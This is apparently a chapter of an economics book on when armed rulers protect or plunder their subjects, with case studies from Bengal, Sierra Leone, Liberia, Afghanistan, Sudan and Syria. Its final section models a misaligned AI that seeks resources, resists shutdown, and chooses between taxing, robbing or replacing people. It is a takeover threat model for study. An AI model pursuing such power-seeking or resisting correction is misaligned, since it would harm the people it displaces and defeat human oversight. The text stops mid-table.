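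Later researchers dispute both the timing and the result. Banerjee and Iyer found that yields diverged mainly after 1965, when new seeds and fertilizers arrived. That delay is odd if landlords had been discouraging investment since 1793. Kapur and Kim (2006), in *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India*, found that cultivator areas were already ahead before independence. Iversen, Palmer-Jones and Sen, in *On The Colonial Origins of Agricultural Development in India*, argue that Banerjee and Iyer misclassified the Central Provinces, and that correcting this removes the support for their main finding on agriculture. The evidence that landlord systems did lasting harm is therefore suggestive at best. It also compares two British systems, so it cannot show whether either served farmers better than the nawabs had.

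### From company rule to direct rule

Parliament eventually ended the conflict between the East India Company's roles as merchant and ruler by taking away its trade. It opened trade with India to other British firms in 1813 and made the company stop trading altogether in 1833. Shareholders then received a fixed 10.5 percent a year out of Indian taxes, so they no longer gained if India prospered. Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown in 1858, after the rebellion of 1857.

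The VOC faced much weaker oversight, since its directors came from the same merchant families that ran Dutch cities, but insolvency ended its rule. Phillips and Sharman find that for most of the eighteenth century, the growing cost of governing its territories exceeded its trade earnings. A war with Britain in the 1780s ruined it, the Dutch state took it over in 1796, and its charter lapsed at the end of 1799.

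Neither the Dutch nor the British government reliably protected the people it took over from the companies. From 1830, the Dutch government made Javanese villagers grow coffee, sugar and indigo for export, and by the 1850s this system supplied roughly a third of the government's revenue. In India, the Crown's officials had salaries and careers instead of private trade, but millions of people still died in the famine of 1876–78, when the government limited relief to save money and merchants went on exporting grain.

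## Why some warlords never provide public goods

The East India Company neglected Bengal's taxpayers but kept revenue offices and courts running because it needed their taxes. Some rulers hold a territory for years without maintaining even these institutions. In the late twentieth century, several African presidents and rebel leaders let government offices decay and lived on private deals in diamonds, timber and other exports.

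In *Warlord Politics and African States* (1998), the political scientist William Reno argues that rulers of weak states reject economic development, often with good reason, when it could enrich people who might challenge them. Robinson's dictators neglected roads for a similar reason, but Reno extends the argument to the government's own departments. Whoever runs a customs service or a health ministry can use its staff and money to build a following, so a ruler who fears a coup may feel safer if these departments barely work.

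A private income strengthens this motive. In the earlier example based on Robinson's model, a ruler who received half of all output rejected any project that added less than 3.9 tons for each ton he spent. Suppose he instead lives off a diamond field and receives only a twentieth of what everyone else produces. If nothing else changes, he will reject any project that adds less than 39 tons for each ton spent, and very few schools or roads would add that much.

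### Siaka Stevens and the shadow state

Reno developed the idea of a shadow state from his research in Sierra Leone. In *Clandestine Economies, Violence and States in Africa*, he describes it as personal rule behind a front of laws and government offices. The ruler stays in power by controlling who can profit from legal and illegal markets. He keeps the formal government because foreign firms and officials will deal with it.

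Siaka Stevens, who governed Sierra Leone from 1968 to 1985, had good reason to distrust institutions. In 1967 army officers arrested him just after he took the oath as prime minister, and in 1971 others tried to overthrow him. He built up an armed police unit to counter the army and took control of the diamond trade. His government bought a majority of the main mining company, and he and a few associates decided who could dig and export. Legal diamond exports fell from about two million carats in 1970 to 595,000 in 1980, largely because dealers smuggled them out.

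Smuggling cost the treasury tax revenue, but it could still benefit Stevens. Taxes would have gone through a ministry and paid for services that also reached his opponents. Permission to mine or smuggle went to individuals, who knew they owed it to him and could lose it by changing sides.

In *The Distinctive Political Logic of Weak States* (1998), Reno argues that such rulers drop teachers and nurses because teachers and nurses cost money and do little to control rivals. Foreign lenders who demand spending cuts can give a ruler an excuse to do this. Sierra Leone was poor, and poverty would also close schools. But Stevens found money for his armed police while other services decayed, which is better evidence for Reno's argument.

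In *When Things Fell Apart* (2008), Robert Bates asked why so many African rulers turned to predation at around the same time. His answer builds on his earlier model, in which a specialist in violence protects people only while he gains more from taxing them than from looting them. Government revenue fell in the economic crises of the 1970s and 1980s. Then the Cold War ended, and demands for elections made many rulers expect to lose office. Valuable minerals also gave them something to seize. All of this made looting more attractive, so pressure for democracy could increase predation before it led to accountable government.

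Bates's explanation fits the 1990s better than it fits Stevens, who began building his shadow state before the worst of the economic crisis and retired peacefully after 17 years. Stevens may have lasted partly because he had weakened every institution that could remove him. If so, neglecting public services helped him stay in power, the reverse of what Olson expected.

### Charles Taylor's Greater Liberia

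Charles Taylor invaded Liberia with a rebel force on Christmas Eve 1989, and by 1992 he claimed most of the country and about a quarter of Sierra Leone as "Greater Liberia". According to Reno's *Reinvention of an African patrimonial state* (1995), Greater Liberia had its own currency, bank, radio and television, and for a time a deepwater port. The news organization ProPublica reports that it also had a cabinet, whose ministers Taylor often fired and sometimes beat, and courts with little independence.

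Much of this organization served the export trade. Taylor's brother sold machinery from an abandoned iron mine and used the proceeds to start the bank, which then handled loggers' licence payments. In 1991 Greater Liberia was France's third-largest source of tropical timber. Taylor allegedly handed the port and its customs collection to a private company. He also let members of prominent families in the capital, Monrovia, share in the timber trade, which made them less likely to join his enemies. In 1991 and 1992 his allies held the diamond fields of eastern Sierra Leone.

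When Taylor's men took over a rubber plantation run by the American company Firestone, some of the plantation's Liberian managers tried to run it for him, but they couldn't maintain millions of trees and had no ships or buyers. Firestone later signed an agreement, which ProPublica published, to pay Taylor's government in return for protection. The company spent $35.3 million on the plantation between June 1990 and February 1993. Taylor protected a business that paid him, as a stationary bandit would, but he had no similar reason to protect a village that grew its own rice.

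Taylor had a reason to let his men rob villages. According to Reno, he didn't pay his fighters but promised that they could loot the areas they conquered. Allies who had joined for profit would also leave for a better offer.

Estimates of Taylor's income vary widely. Reno reports an allegation that a group of mining companies paid him $10 million a month, or $120 million a year. ProPublica cites a 1996 State Department estimate of at most $75 million a year. The mining figure is probably too high or applies to only a few months.

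Taylor won Liberia's presidency in 1997, which gave him a stake in nearly the whole country. Global Witness's *Taylor-made* (2001) estimates that the timber trade made at least $100 million in profit in 2000, yet Monrovia had no public electricity supply when he resigned in 2003. Olson's theory could explain this, since new rebels had been attacking since 1999 and Taylor may not have expected to rule for long. But in the calmer years before 1999, Taylor had built up personal security units and neglected the regular army, as Reno's argument would predict.

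### Warlords who work for other states

Taylor sold access to forests and mines, but a warlord can also sell his services to governments. Marten's *Warlords* (2012) describes warlords as people who control small territories through force and patronage. A medieval lord could conquer his neighbours and become a king. Today, recognized states claim almost all land and other governments oppose changes to borders, so a warlord usually does better as a middleman. A government pays him to prevent unrest in an area, or a foreign power pays him to keep that government out, and he shares the money with his followers.

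Suppose a government pays a warlord $10 million a year to control a border valley, where he also collects $1 million in taxes. If he spent $500,000 a year on roads and courts, his taxes would double, leaving him $500,000 better off. But if the valley became peaceful, the government might no longer need him. If the improvements raised his chance of losing the $10 million by even 10 percentage points, his expected loss would be $1 million a year, more than the $500,000 he gained, so he would do better to leave the valley poor and dangerous.

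Marten's best evidence that governments can do without warlords comes from Georgia. President Eduard Shevardnadze tolerated Aslan Abashidze, who ran the Black Sea region of Ajara. Shevardnadze's successor, Mikheil Saakashvili, removed Abashidze within months of taking office in 2004. In Upper Kodori, another warlord's territory, Saakashvili won over local families partly by spending $10 million on construction for at most 2,500 people.

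In *Roundtable, Volume V, No. 1*, a published discussion of Marten's book, Hale, Edelstein and colleagues (2013) questioned how far the Georgian example applies elsewhere. Edelstein suspected that Saakashvili had inherited a stronger state than Shevardnadze had. Marten replied that the two states were about equally strong and that Shevardnadze would almost certainly have succeeded if he had tried. Comparing two presidents of one country cannot settle this disagreement. Reno objected that many warlords were popular and that many attempts to build states were unpopular. Marten agreed that people sometimes prefer a warlord, as Iraq's Sunnis did when the alternative was a hostile government, but she had left legitimacy out of her book because she saw no good way to measure it.

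Ramzan Kadyrov, one of Marten's cases, complicates her argument. Vladimir Putin raised him to power in Chechnya, and Kadyrov rebuilt the city of Grozny, largely with money from Moscow. So a warlord who lives on a patron's money may still provide public goods if the patron wants them.

### Recruits who join for the loot

Even a leader who wants to protect farmers needs fighters who will obey him. In *Inside Rebellion* (2007), Weinstein argues that rebel groups with easy money attract "consumers", who want quick rewards, rather than "investors", who will make sacrifices for a distant victory. A leader cannot tell them apart by asking, since both will say they believe in the cause.

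An armed group too poor to pay recruits when they join can screen out the impatient ones. In a hypothetical example, the danger and lost work of joining are as bad for a recruit as losing 20 goats, and victory in five years would bring him 100. An investor with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 values that victory at 59 goats today, so he joins. A consumer with a factor of 0.5 values it at 3 and stays home. If the group can pay every recruit 30 goats up front, both join. The consumers will then rob villagers whenever they gain more from it than from following orders, and a leader who punishes them may lose much of his army.

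Weinstein interviewed nearly 200 fighters and civilians in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru. Uganda's National Resistance Army, which had little money in the early 1980s, let villagers elect councils. The councils supplied food and recruits, and could report soldiers who misbehaved to commanders, who punished them. Mozambique's Renamo, which had a foreign patron, took food and women by force. One villager recalled that the rebels fired in the air to demand food from his family, decided they had been given too little, and took everything in the house.

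These groups differed in many ways besides money, so the comparison within Peru is more useful. The Shining Path, a communist rebel group, generally chose its victims deliberately and punished members who broke its rules. Its branch in the Upper Huallaga Valley, which lived off the drug trade, became undisciplined and abusive. The branch shared the main organization's name and ideology, which makes drug money a likelier cause of the difference. But discipline doesn't ensure restraint, because a leader can also use it to carry out massacres, and the main organization killed a great many civilians.

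In *Paul Staniland studies armed groups in Kashmir in a new paper*, Blattman quotes Staniland's conclusion that groups with strong existing ties can absorb large resources without losing discipline. This suggests that a leader who builds a loyal force before he captures a mine will control his men better than one who recruits with the mine's profits.

### Afghan strongmen who governed

A few of Afghanistan's warlords governed fairly well. In *Warlords, strongman governors, and the state in Afghanistan* (2014), Mukhopadhyay argues that, under certain conditions, warlords can govern effectively on behalf of a state. Her main cases are Atta Mohammad Noor in the northern province of Balkh and Gul Agha Sherzai in the eastern province of Nangarhar. Both had been commanders before President Hamid Karzai made them governors in the mid-2000s.

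*Warlords as Bureaucrats* (Mukhopadhyay 2009), an earlier study published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes how the warlords governing Balkh and Nangarhar combined the powers of their office with personal networks to keep order and deliver development. Its summary credits them with successes in security, reconstruction and fighting the drug trade, but warns that this way of governing brings corruption and human rights abuses. UN figures on opium poppies show how much these governors could do. Cultivation in Balkh fell from about 7,200 hectares in 2006 to almost none in 2007, and in Nangarhar it fell from about 18,700 hectares in 2007 to almost none in 2008.

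Poppy bans were mainly what foreign donors wanted, and they took away many farmers' best cash crop. The bans are therefore better evidence of the governors' ability to enforce a policy than of their service to the people. Roads, trade and relative safety in Mazar-i-Sharif, Balkh's capital, are stronger evidence that residents benefited.

Atta and Sherzai probably differed from Taylor in three ways. They had local rivals, which made an appointment from Karzai valuable, and Karzai could give the post to someone else. Donors rewarded them for visible results, whereas the firms that paid Taylor mostly wanted timber, rubber and ore. Atta and Sherzai could also profit from ordinary trade and construction, which needed safe roads. Customs revenue from trade with Iran made Ismail Khan in Herat, another of Mukhopadhyay's cases, less dependent on Karzai, who removed him in 2004. But Khan had also paved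 roads and built parks, so a warlord who can tax a busy trading city may provide public goods even if no one above him asks for them.

Marten's warning still applies. Atta refused to leave office for three months after a later president dismissed him in December 2017. He fled when the Taliban captured Mazar-i-Sharif in August 2021. The order he had kept depended heavily on him, his allies and foreign support, and much of it disappeared with them.

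### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) had all of Atta's advantages and more, but treated most of the towns they captured far worse. Omar al-Bashir, then Sudan's president, created the RSF in 2013 from militias that had fought for him in Darfur, partly to protect himself from his own army. Their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, took over a major gold field in 2017 and earned money by sending fighters to the war in Yemen. He helped depose Bashir in 2019 and went to war with the army in April 2023.

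Gold and foreign support have kept the RSF fighting. UN experts estimated that the gold mined in RSF-held parts of Darfur in 2024 was worth about $860 million. They also found reports that the United Arab Emirates had sent the RSF weapons through Chad to be credible. The Emirates deny sending them. With this income, Hemedti could pay for a war without reviving the economy of the places he held.

The RSF occupied much of Khartoum, Sudan's capital, for almost two years before the army retook it in March 2025. Fighters emptied homes, banks and hospitals, and looters stripped copper from the power network. In Gezira, one of the country's main farming regions, they robbed villages of grain and machinery. The front was moving, so the RSF might not hold an area for long and had less reason to preserve it. That explains some of the looting, but many fighters also had little or no regular pay.

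The RSF killed people it could have taxed when it captured El Fasher in October 2025, after besieging the city for about 18 months. In February 2026 the UN human rights office reported that it had documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days of the final assault. UN investigators found that fighters had singled out non-Arab groups, especially the Zaghawa, and that the attack bore the hallmarks of genocide. Some fighters were also after money, since they held fleeing people for ransom, but looting does not explain why they killed people because of their ethnic group.

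UN investigators judged the crimes in El Fasher part of a planned operation that senior commanders had publicly endorsed. Hemedti admitted that his men had committed abuses and promised an investigation. If he could not control them, El Fasher would be an extreme example of Weinstein's argument. The investigators' conclusion is more convincing, because the RSF and allied militias had carried out similar killings of the Masalit people in El Geneina in 2023 and had plenty of time to change.

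In 2025 the RSF and its allies also formed a rival government in the Darfur city of Nyala, led by Hemedti. Its founding documents promised equal rights and a secular, decentralized state. The RSF had held Nyala since October 2023 and set up police and courts there, which suggests that it governed somewhat more where it felt secure. But residents kept reporting kidnappings for ransom, and aid groups supplied much of the health care and food.

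### A checklist for armed rulers

Income from an enclave, such as a mine or a plantation, probably matters most to whether an armed group will serve the people it rules. This income can pay for a war and attract opportunistic recruits, and it frees the ruler from relying on taxpayers, as oil does in some states. No single problem is decisive, however. M23, for example, has a foreign patron but still depends on ordinary taxes.

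| What breaks the link | What to ask | When a ruler may still provide public goods |
|---|---|---|
| Income from enclaves | Could he pay his men if the farms and shops outside the enclave failed? | He also earns a lot from ordinary trade, as Ismail Khan did in Herat |
| Foreign patrons | What does the patron want for its money? | The patron pays for order and services and can replace him, as in Balkh |
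| Fear of rivals | Does he fund tax offices, schools and courts, or mainly his own guards? | Growth makes him safer, as it did for rulers in South Korea and Taiwan |
| Commanders who cannot control their men | Do fighters get regular pay, and does anyone punish them for robbing civilians? | The group built strong ties and discipline before it had money, as in Uganda |

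## How rulers who took power by force gain recognition

An armed group that seizes a country can start taxing its people at once. But it needs other governments' cooperation to draw on the country's reserves abroad, borrow from the World Bank or speak for the country at the United Nations.

Governments distinguish between recognizing a state, which means accepting that a territory is an independent country, and recognizing a government, which means accepting that certain people speak for that country. Other governments accept that Afghanistan is a state, whoever rules in Kabul. Somaliland has run its own affairs since 1991, but most governments regard its territory as part of Somalia. The Rapid Support Forces' rival government wants other states to accept it as the government of Sudan, not as the government of a new country.

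### Three rules for new governments

The oldest rule is to deal with whoever is in control. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, overthrew the president and ruled until August 1919. The next government cancelled his contracts, and Britain objected on behalf of a bank and an oil company. William Howard Taft, the US chief justice, arbitrated the dispute in 1923. In *Great Britain/Costa Rica (Tinoco Case)*, he asked whether people had accepted Tinoco's control and whether any rival government had existed. Taft held that Tinoco's had been a real government because he had governed peacefully for about two years. Since every revolution breaks the constitution, Tinoco's having done so did not change the ruling.

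Twenty states had recognized Tinoco, but the United States refused because he had taken power illegally, and Britain followed its lead. Taft thought a refusal on those grounds was weak evidence about who had controlled Costa Rica. By then Britain was arguing that Tinoco's government had been genuine, because British companies would lose money if it had not been.

In 1907, the Ecuadorian diplomat Carlos Tobar proposed a stricter rule, that states refuse to recognize governments that came to power through coups or revolutions. The Central American republics adopted a version of it that year, agreeing to withhold recognition until free elections had restored constitutional order. Tinoco held an election and won by about 61,000 votes to 259. According to Taft, every signatory except Nicaragua accepted the election as sufficient.

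Mexico had reason to dislike such tests because the United States had withheld recognition from its government in the early 1920s, partly to protect American oil companies. In September 1930 the foreign minister, Genaro Estrada, announced that Mexico would keep or withdraw its diplomats without judging whether a foreign government was legitimate. The American lawyer Philip Jessup, who discussed the policy in *Estrada Doctrine* (1931), thought recognition had become a powerful weapon for rich states and a necessity for weak governments.

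In 1980 Britain adopted a policy of recognizing only states, not governments. The policy is hard to follow when two groups claim to govern the same country, because diplomats have to choose which one to deal with. In 2011 Britain made an exception and recognized Libya's rebels as the country's government.

### How the UN decides who speaks for a country

Each year, the UN General Assembly appoints nine countries to a Credentials Committee, which checks that delegates represent their governments. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister is supposed to sign each delegation's papers. The check is usually a formality. The committee's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024) lists 84 countries that had sent formal papers, 106 that had sent copies or letters, and one, Sierra Leone, that had sent nothing. The committee accepted the delegates of the first two groups on the understanding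 that the second group would send formal papers later.

For each of the two remaining UN members, Afghanistan and Myanmar, the committee had received two letters naming different delegates. It postponed both decisions without a vote. Postponement leaves the existing envoy in place, so it favours the government that lost power. The Taliban also failed to get the seat when they ruled from 1996 to 2001, according to Dawn's *Afghan Taliban administration, Myanmar junta not allowed into UN for now*. On 2 December 2026, Myanmar's ambassador kept his seat after another postponement, almost six years after the army overthrew the government that appointed him, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026).

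China, Russia and the United States all sit on the UN Credentials Committee, and postponing a decision on who holds a country's seat lets them avoid a public fight. The General Assembly can still decide by vote, as it did in 2011 when it seated the Libyan rebels by 114 votes to 17. A group can hold a seat without controlling the country. The Khmer Rouge kept Cambodia's seat for years after Vietnam drove them from the capital in 1979.

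### What recognition is worth

The philosopher Thomas Pogge argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that other states give two privileges to almost anyone who controls a country, including a group that overpowered its government. The resource privilege lets a ruler sell the country's oil or minerals and make the buyer the legal owner. Thieves who overpower a warehouse's guards cannot do the same with the goods they steal. The borrowing privilege lets a ruler take out loans that later governments must repay.

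These privileges can encourage coups. Suppose a group of officers has a 20 percent chance of seizing power, and the danger and bribes involved cost them the equivalent of $30 million. If holding office is worth $100 million in local taxes, their expected gain is $20 million, so they don't attempt a coup. If the right to sell oil and borrow abroad adds another $100 million, their expected gain rises to $40 million, and they try. Tobar's rule would remove this added incentive, provided that buyers and lenders complied.

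Taft accepted that a usurper's debts normally bind the country (the borrowing privilege), but he rejected the Royal Bank of Canada's claim. In Tinoco's last weeks, the bank had paid out $200,000, half to Tinoco for a trip abroad and half to his brother for four years' salary and expenses, paid in advance, as minister to Italy. Taft held that the bank must have known the brothers were taking the money for themselves. The bank would have had a much stronger claim if it had lent the same sum to pay soldiers.

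He also rejected the oil company's claim to a concession covering half the country, because Tinoco's own constitution required the whole congress to approve the concession's tax terms and only one chamber had. To prevent such deals, Pogge suggested that a young democracy could announce that it would never repay money lent to anyone who overthrew it, which would make banks less willing to lend to a usurper.

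Recognition also helps weak governments survive. In *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (1982), the political scientists Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg distinguished a state's actual control of its territory from its legal status. By Weber's definition, Chad had at times stopped being a state, because rival armies divided the country and no government controlled it. Other countries still treated it as one, and its neighbours did not divide its territory among themselves. A recognised ruler can neglect distant provinces and still receive aid, arms and loans on behalf of the whole country.

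### The Taliban

After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion of reserves that the previous government had held in New York. In 2022 it moved half of the money to a Swiss fund for the Afghan people, outside the Taliban's control, while families of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001 sued for the other half. In 2023 an American judge ruled against the families, partly because using the reserves to pay the Taliban's debts would have meant treating the Taliban as Afghanistan's government.

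Russia became the first country to recognize the Taliban government in July 2025, after taking the group off its list of banned organizations. Its motives had more to do with security and trade than with how the Taliban treat Afghans. *Russia hosts a Taliban delegation, others for consultations on Afghanistan* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov praised the Taliban for fighting the Islamic State group and drug trafficking, and called any NATO military presence in Afghanistan unacceptable. The two governments had signed a military cooperation agreement that May, and in November a Russian deputy prime minister went to Kabul to discuss trade and investment.

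Russia was still the only country to have recognised the Taliban government by early November 2026, according to IANS's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026). But China, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan had accepted Taliban ambassadors, and ambassadors from those three countries, as well as from Qatar and Belarus, had presented their credentials in Kabul. A university lecturer quoted by IANS said the main conditions for recognition were an inclusive government, respect for human rights and keeping the promises the Taliban made to the United States at Doha in 2020. Andisha (2026), in *A System Working*, noted that the Taliban still had no UN seat after five years.

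The Taliban have done some of what foreign governments wanted. They banned opium poppies in April 2022, and UN surveys found that cultivation fell by about 95 percent within a year. But they have kept girls out of secondary schools and women out of universities. Hürriyet Daily News' *Five years on, Taliban broadens diplomatic ties* describes concerns over women's rights as an obstacle to recognition, even as trade, security and migration bring more governments into contact with Kabul.

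This contact has given the Taliban part of what Pogge thought came with recognition. In January 2023 they signed a 25-year oil contract with a Chinese company, although China did not recognize them. (They cancelled it in 2025, accusing the company of breaking its terms.) A ruler can therefore sell resources without formal recognition if he finds a buyer whose government will tolerate the sale. Frozen reserves and World Bank loans are harder to get without recognition.

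### Syria under Ahmed al-Sharaa

Ahmed al-Sharaa once led al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. He broke with al-Qaeda in 2016. From 2017 his group, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), ran most of the north-western province of Idlib through a civilian administration that taxed trade across the Turkish border. In December 2024 HTS led the offensive that overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. Less than two weeks later, the United States withdrew the $10 million reward it had offered for information on al-Sharaa.

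Al-Sharaa's government faced no rival claim to Syria's UN seat. Assad fled to Russia without setting up a rival government, and Syria's diplomats in New York began to work for the new one. The Credentials Committee had accepted Syria's delegation only weeks before, when Assad was still in power. If Assad had kept part of the country and sent his own envoy, the committee might well have left that envoy in place, as it did with the envoy of Afghanistan's ousted government.

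Lifting sanctions took longer. President Trump announced in May 2025 that he would lift US sanctions, and met al-Sharaa in Riyadh the next day. The European Union ended its economic sanctions that month, and in July the United States took HTS off its list of foreign terrorist organizations. Saudi Arabia and Qatar paid Syria's arrears of about $15 million to the World Bank, which then approved a $146 million grant for electricity. In November the UN Security Council removed al-Sharaa from its sanctions list, and he visited the White House a few days later. In December, Congress repealed the Caesar Act, which had threatened foreign firms with sanctions for doing business with Syria's government. The repeal required regular reports on Syria's conduct.

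| | The Taliban | Al-Sharaa's government |
|---|---|---|
| What foreign governments asked for | Action against armed groups and drugs, an inclusive government, schooling for girls | Action against Islamic State and foreign fighters, an end to chemical weapons, protection of minorities, better relations with Israel |
| What it gave | A poppy ban, a campaign against Islamic State, military cooperation with Russia | Membership of the coalition against Islamic State, access for weapons inspectors, talks with Israel |
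| What it held back | Schooling for girls, a share of power for other groups | Removal of all foreign fighters, full relations with Israel, real limits on the president |
| What it received | Recognition by Russia and ambassadors from several other countries, but no UN seat | The UN seat, relief from most sanctions, access to the World Bank |

Al-Sharaa conceded more than the Taliban did, but mostly on foreign security. He appointed ministers from several minorities and left girls' schools open. He also gave himself the right to choose a third of parliament, and local electoral colleges picked most of the rest in October 2025. In March 2025, fighters, including some from government forces, took part in massacres on the coast that killed about 1,400 people, mostly Alawites, the religious minority Assad belongs to. Trump announced the end of sanctions two months later.

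This comparison suggests that foreign governments care more about what a ruler does for their security than about how he governs. Conduct at home still matters, since the Taliban's treatment of women has clearly lost them support. Al-Sharaa also had powerful friends in Turkey and the Gulf and had driven out a government allied with Iran, while the Taliban had just beaten the United States.

### Does recognition make rulers govern better?

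Recognition could make a ruler more patient. In the earlier goat example, cutting an armed group's yearly risk of losing power from 25 to 10 percent was enough to make taxing yield more than seizing everything. If recognition brings a ruler arms and allies that reduce his risk by this much, he may tax his subjects instead of taking all they have. But recognition can also make him depend less on his subjects, because foreign loans and aid can replace taxes, as oil money does in a rentier state.

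Tinoco's last months fit the argument about patience. While he was secure, the courts sat and congress passed laws. In 1919, when invaders were in the north and his fall was expected, his government sold its silver reserve, printed irregular banknotes and paid the two brothers their $200,000. The American refusal to recognize him may have contributed, since the United States had warned its citizens that it would not help them recover money they lent him. But he had also become unpopular at home, so recognition might not have saved him.

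Somaliland offers the best-known evidence that a ruler may govern better without foreign money. In *Taxation, Political Accountability and Foreign Aid* (2012), the political scientist Nicholas Eubank argued that its government had to bargain for revenue because it was not eligible for aid. Much of that revenue came from the port of Berbera. In 1992 Somaliland's first president tried to take the port by force, and the clan that held it defeated him. Clan elders chose the next president, Mohamed Egal, at a conference in 1993, and he borrowed from merchants to disarm the militias and rebuild the government. Bargaining over revenue gave people outside the government a way to demand representation. Somaliland later began holding elections, and opposition candidates won the presidency in 2010 and 2024.

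Lack of aid cannot be the whole explanation. Neighbouring Puntland also began with a port and little foreign help, yet in 2024 a parliament selected by clan elders still chose its president. The president who attacked Berbera was as short of money as Egal, and he turned to bargaining only after his soldiers lost. The political settlement also did not satisfy everyone, and in 2023 eastern clans, many of whom wanted to stay in Somalia, drove Somaliland's army out of the town of Las Anod.

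The Taliban are harder to reconcile with Eubank's argument. They receive no World Bank loans and little direct aid, and they collect roughly $2 billion a year from Afghans. But they have conceded almost nothing to taxpayers, probably because no group of Afghans controls a source of revenue that the Taliban cannot take by force. Foreign donors also pay for food and clinics through the UN and charities, which spares the government some spending without giving taxpayers leverage over it. So isolation can make a ruler depend on his people's money, but taxpayers still need some way to withhold it to win concessions.

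In December 2025 Israel became the first UN member to recognize Somaliland as a state, a decision that Somalia and the African Union condemned. Wider recognition could let Somaliland's government borrow abroad instead of from merchants, and Eubank's argument implies that this would weaken the merchants. This is probably less dangerous than it would have been in 1993, because Somaliland now has a parliament and parties that can contest how a president spends the money.

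Syria is getting foreign money before it has comparable institutions. In January 2026 al-Sharaa's forces also captured the country's largest oil field from a Kurdish-led force. Oil and foreign grants could help him rebuild roads and power stations, and a more secure ruler has good reason to do so. This income also makes it easier for him to put off sharing power with the people who will use this infrastructure.

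## Whether a resource-seeking AI would govern people or replace them

Olson's bandit protects his subjects only because they produce something he can take. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and gives human welfare little or no weight, might have the same reason to tax people and keep them alive if it became strong enough to take whatever it wanted. That reason would disappear if the AI could get more by using their land, energy and materials itself.

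### Why an AI might seek resources whatever its goal

An AI that cleans a factory will clean it more reliably if it controls the spare parts and the electricity, and it cannot clean anything if someone switches it off. Resources, power and survival help with almost any final goal, so AIs with goals as different as cleaning factories, making paperclips and proving theorems might all pursue them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if agents much more intelligent than people had bad enough goals, they would plausibly have this kind of reason to seek power over people.

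The argument doesn't require greed or malice. It is strongest for an AI that plans far ahead and whose goal has no natural stopping point, since an AI that only has to clean one floor by noon gains little from owning a power station. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions the mathematical results that people cite to support the argument. An AI that does seek resources still has to choose how to get them from the people who own them.

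### Thompson's four cases

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025, revised June 2026), the economist Thompson applies Olson's logic to an AI that needs zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and he considers four situations in which the AI faces different constraints.

At first, people can still punish the AI, for example by cutting off its electricity. It would rather steal zinc than buy it, but it buys if it expects punishment. The threat works only if punishing the AI costs people less than putting up with the theft. If a theft costs them the equivalent of 50 tons of zinc and a power cut costs them 30, they will punish it. If the power cut costs them 70, they won't, and the AI steals. (People might still punish it at a loss to deter the next theft, which Thompson's one-round version leaves out.)

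Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. People who lose too much can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. An AI that looks ahead therefore takes less than it could, much as lords charge lower taxes when their peasants can move next door. But this works only if the rivals want the people. A rival whose machines refine zinc better than people do would want the ore but have no reason to compete for refugees. The AIs might also collude, or fight over the land as lords usually did.

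The third case is closest to Olson's. A single AI has no rivals, and people cannot leave. If it seizes everything, it gets *S* now and *s* in each later period, since people who have just lost everything produce less. If it taxes them, it gets *T* every period. With a discount factor of *d*, taxing pays at least as well as stealing if

*T*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *S* + *d*·*s*/(1 − *d*)

which simplifies to

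*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose the AI could either seize 80 tons at once or collect 20 tons in tax every period. If people produced nothing after a seizure, *s* would be zero, and the AI would tax them as long as *d* was at least 0.75. If it could still take 10 tons a period after a seizure, *d* would have to be at least 0.86. If it could still take 20, it would lose nothing by seizing everything first. An AI that could watch every worker and force them all to keep producing might be able to take nearly that much.

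In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs are competing for the same zinc, so people produce only what they need to live on. The AI can then ignore them, or pay them in advance to produce more, as traders paid villagers for ivory before the elephants had been killed. If the zinc would be worth 100 tons to the AI on delivery, and it could gain 60 by ignoring people and working elsewhere, it pays in advance as long as it values later delivery at 60 percent or more of immediate delivery.

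Thompson says people are worse off in each case than in the one before, but under his own payoffs they do better selling on credit than paying tax. The credit case also depends on the AI being unable to produce the goods itself. Coastal traders needed villagers to collect the rubber and ivory, but a capable AI could dig up the ore without human help.

He concludes that people face the worst outcome only if the AI is short-sighted and they can neither punish it nor leave.

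### Whether an AI would be patient

Thompson expects a powerful AI to be patient because software does not age and can survive in backup copies. Almost all of its existence would lie in the future, so it would care more than a mortal king does about what it could collect later.

But a long potential life does not ensure a long time horizon. Like an AI, the East India Company had no natural lifespan, yet the men who ran Bengal for it still plundered the province. An AI that expects its makers to replace it with a newer model next year may also have little reason to wait for next year's taxes. Its goal probably matters more than how long it could last. An AI that values all paperclips equally, no matter when they are made, has reason to plan for the distant future even if it expects to be switched off, provided its factories would keep running.

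Some safety researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the near future, because such AIs would have less reason to gather power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that a short-sighted AI would plunder if it became powerful anyway. Both claims can be true, since a short horizon would make an AI less likely to try to take control but, in Thompson's model, more dangerous if it already had control.

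He also suggests that an AI might promise to limit its taxes so that people would produce more. As with Olson's autocrat, people could not hold the AI to that promise if they had no power to punish it.

### When replacing people pays better than taxing them

The AI in Thompson's model can trade with people, tax them, rob them or ignore them, but it cannot clear them off their land and put its own machines there. The following illustration, which is not Thompson's, adds that option.

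Suppose that the AI can replace people at a cost of *C*, after subtracting anything it seizes from them on the way, and that its machines then yield *R* in each later period. Replacing people is worth

−*C* + *d*·*R*/(1 − *d*)

and it beats taxing them if

*d* > (*C* + *T*)/(*C* + *R*)

Let *T* be 20 tons, *R* 100 tons and *C* 500 tons. The AI will then replace people if *d* is above about 0.87. The table compares its options, again assuming that it could seize 80 tons at once and nothing afterwards.

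| Discount factor | Value of taxing people | Value of seizing everything | Value of replacing people |
|---|---|---|---|
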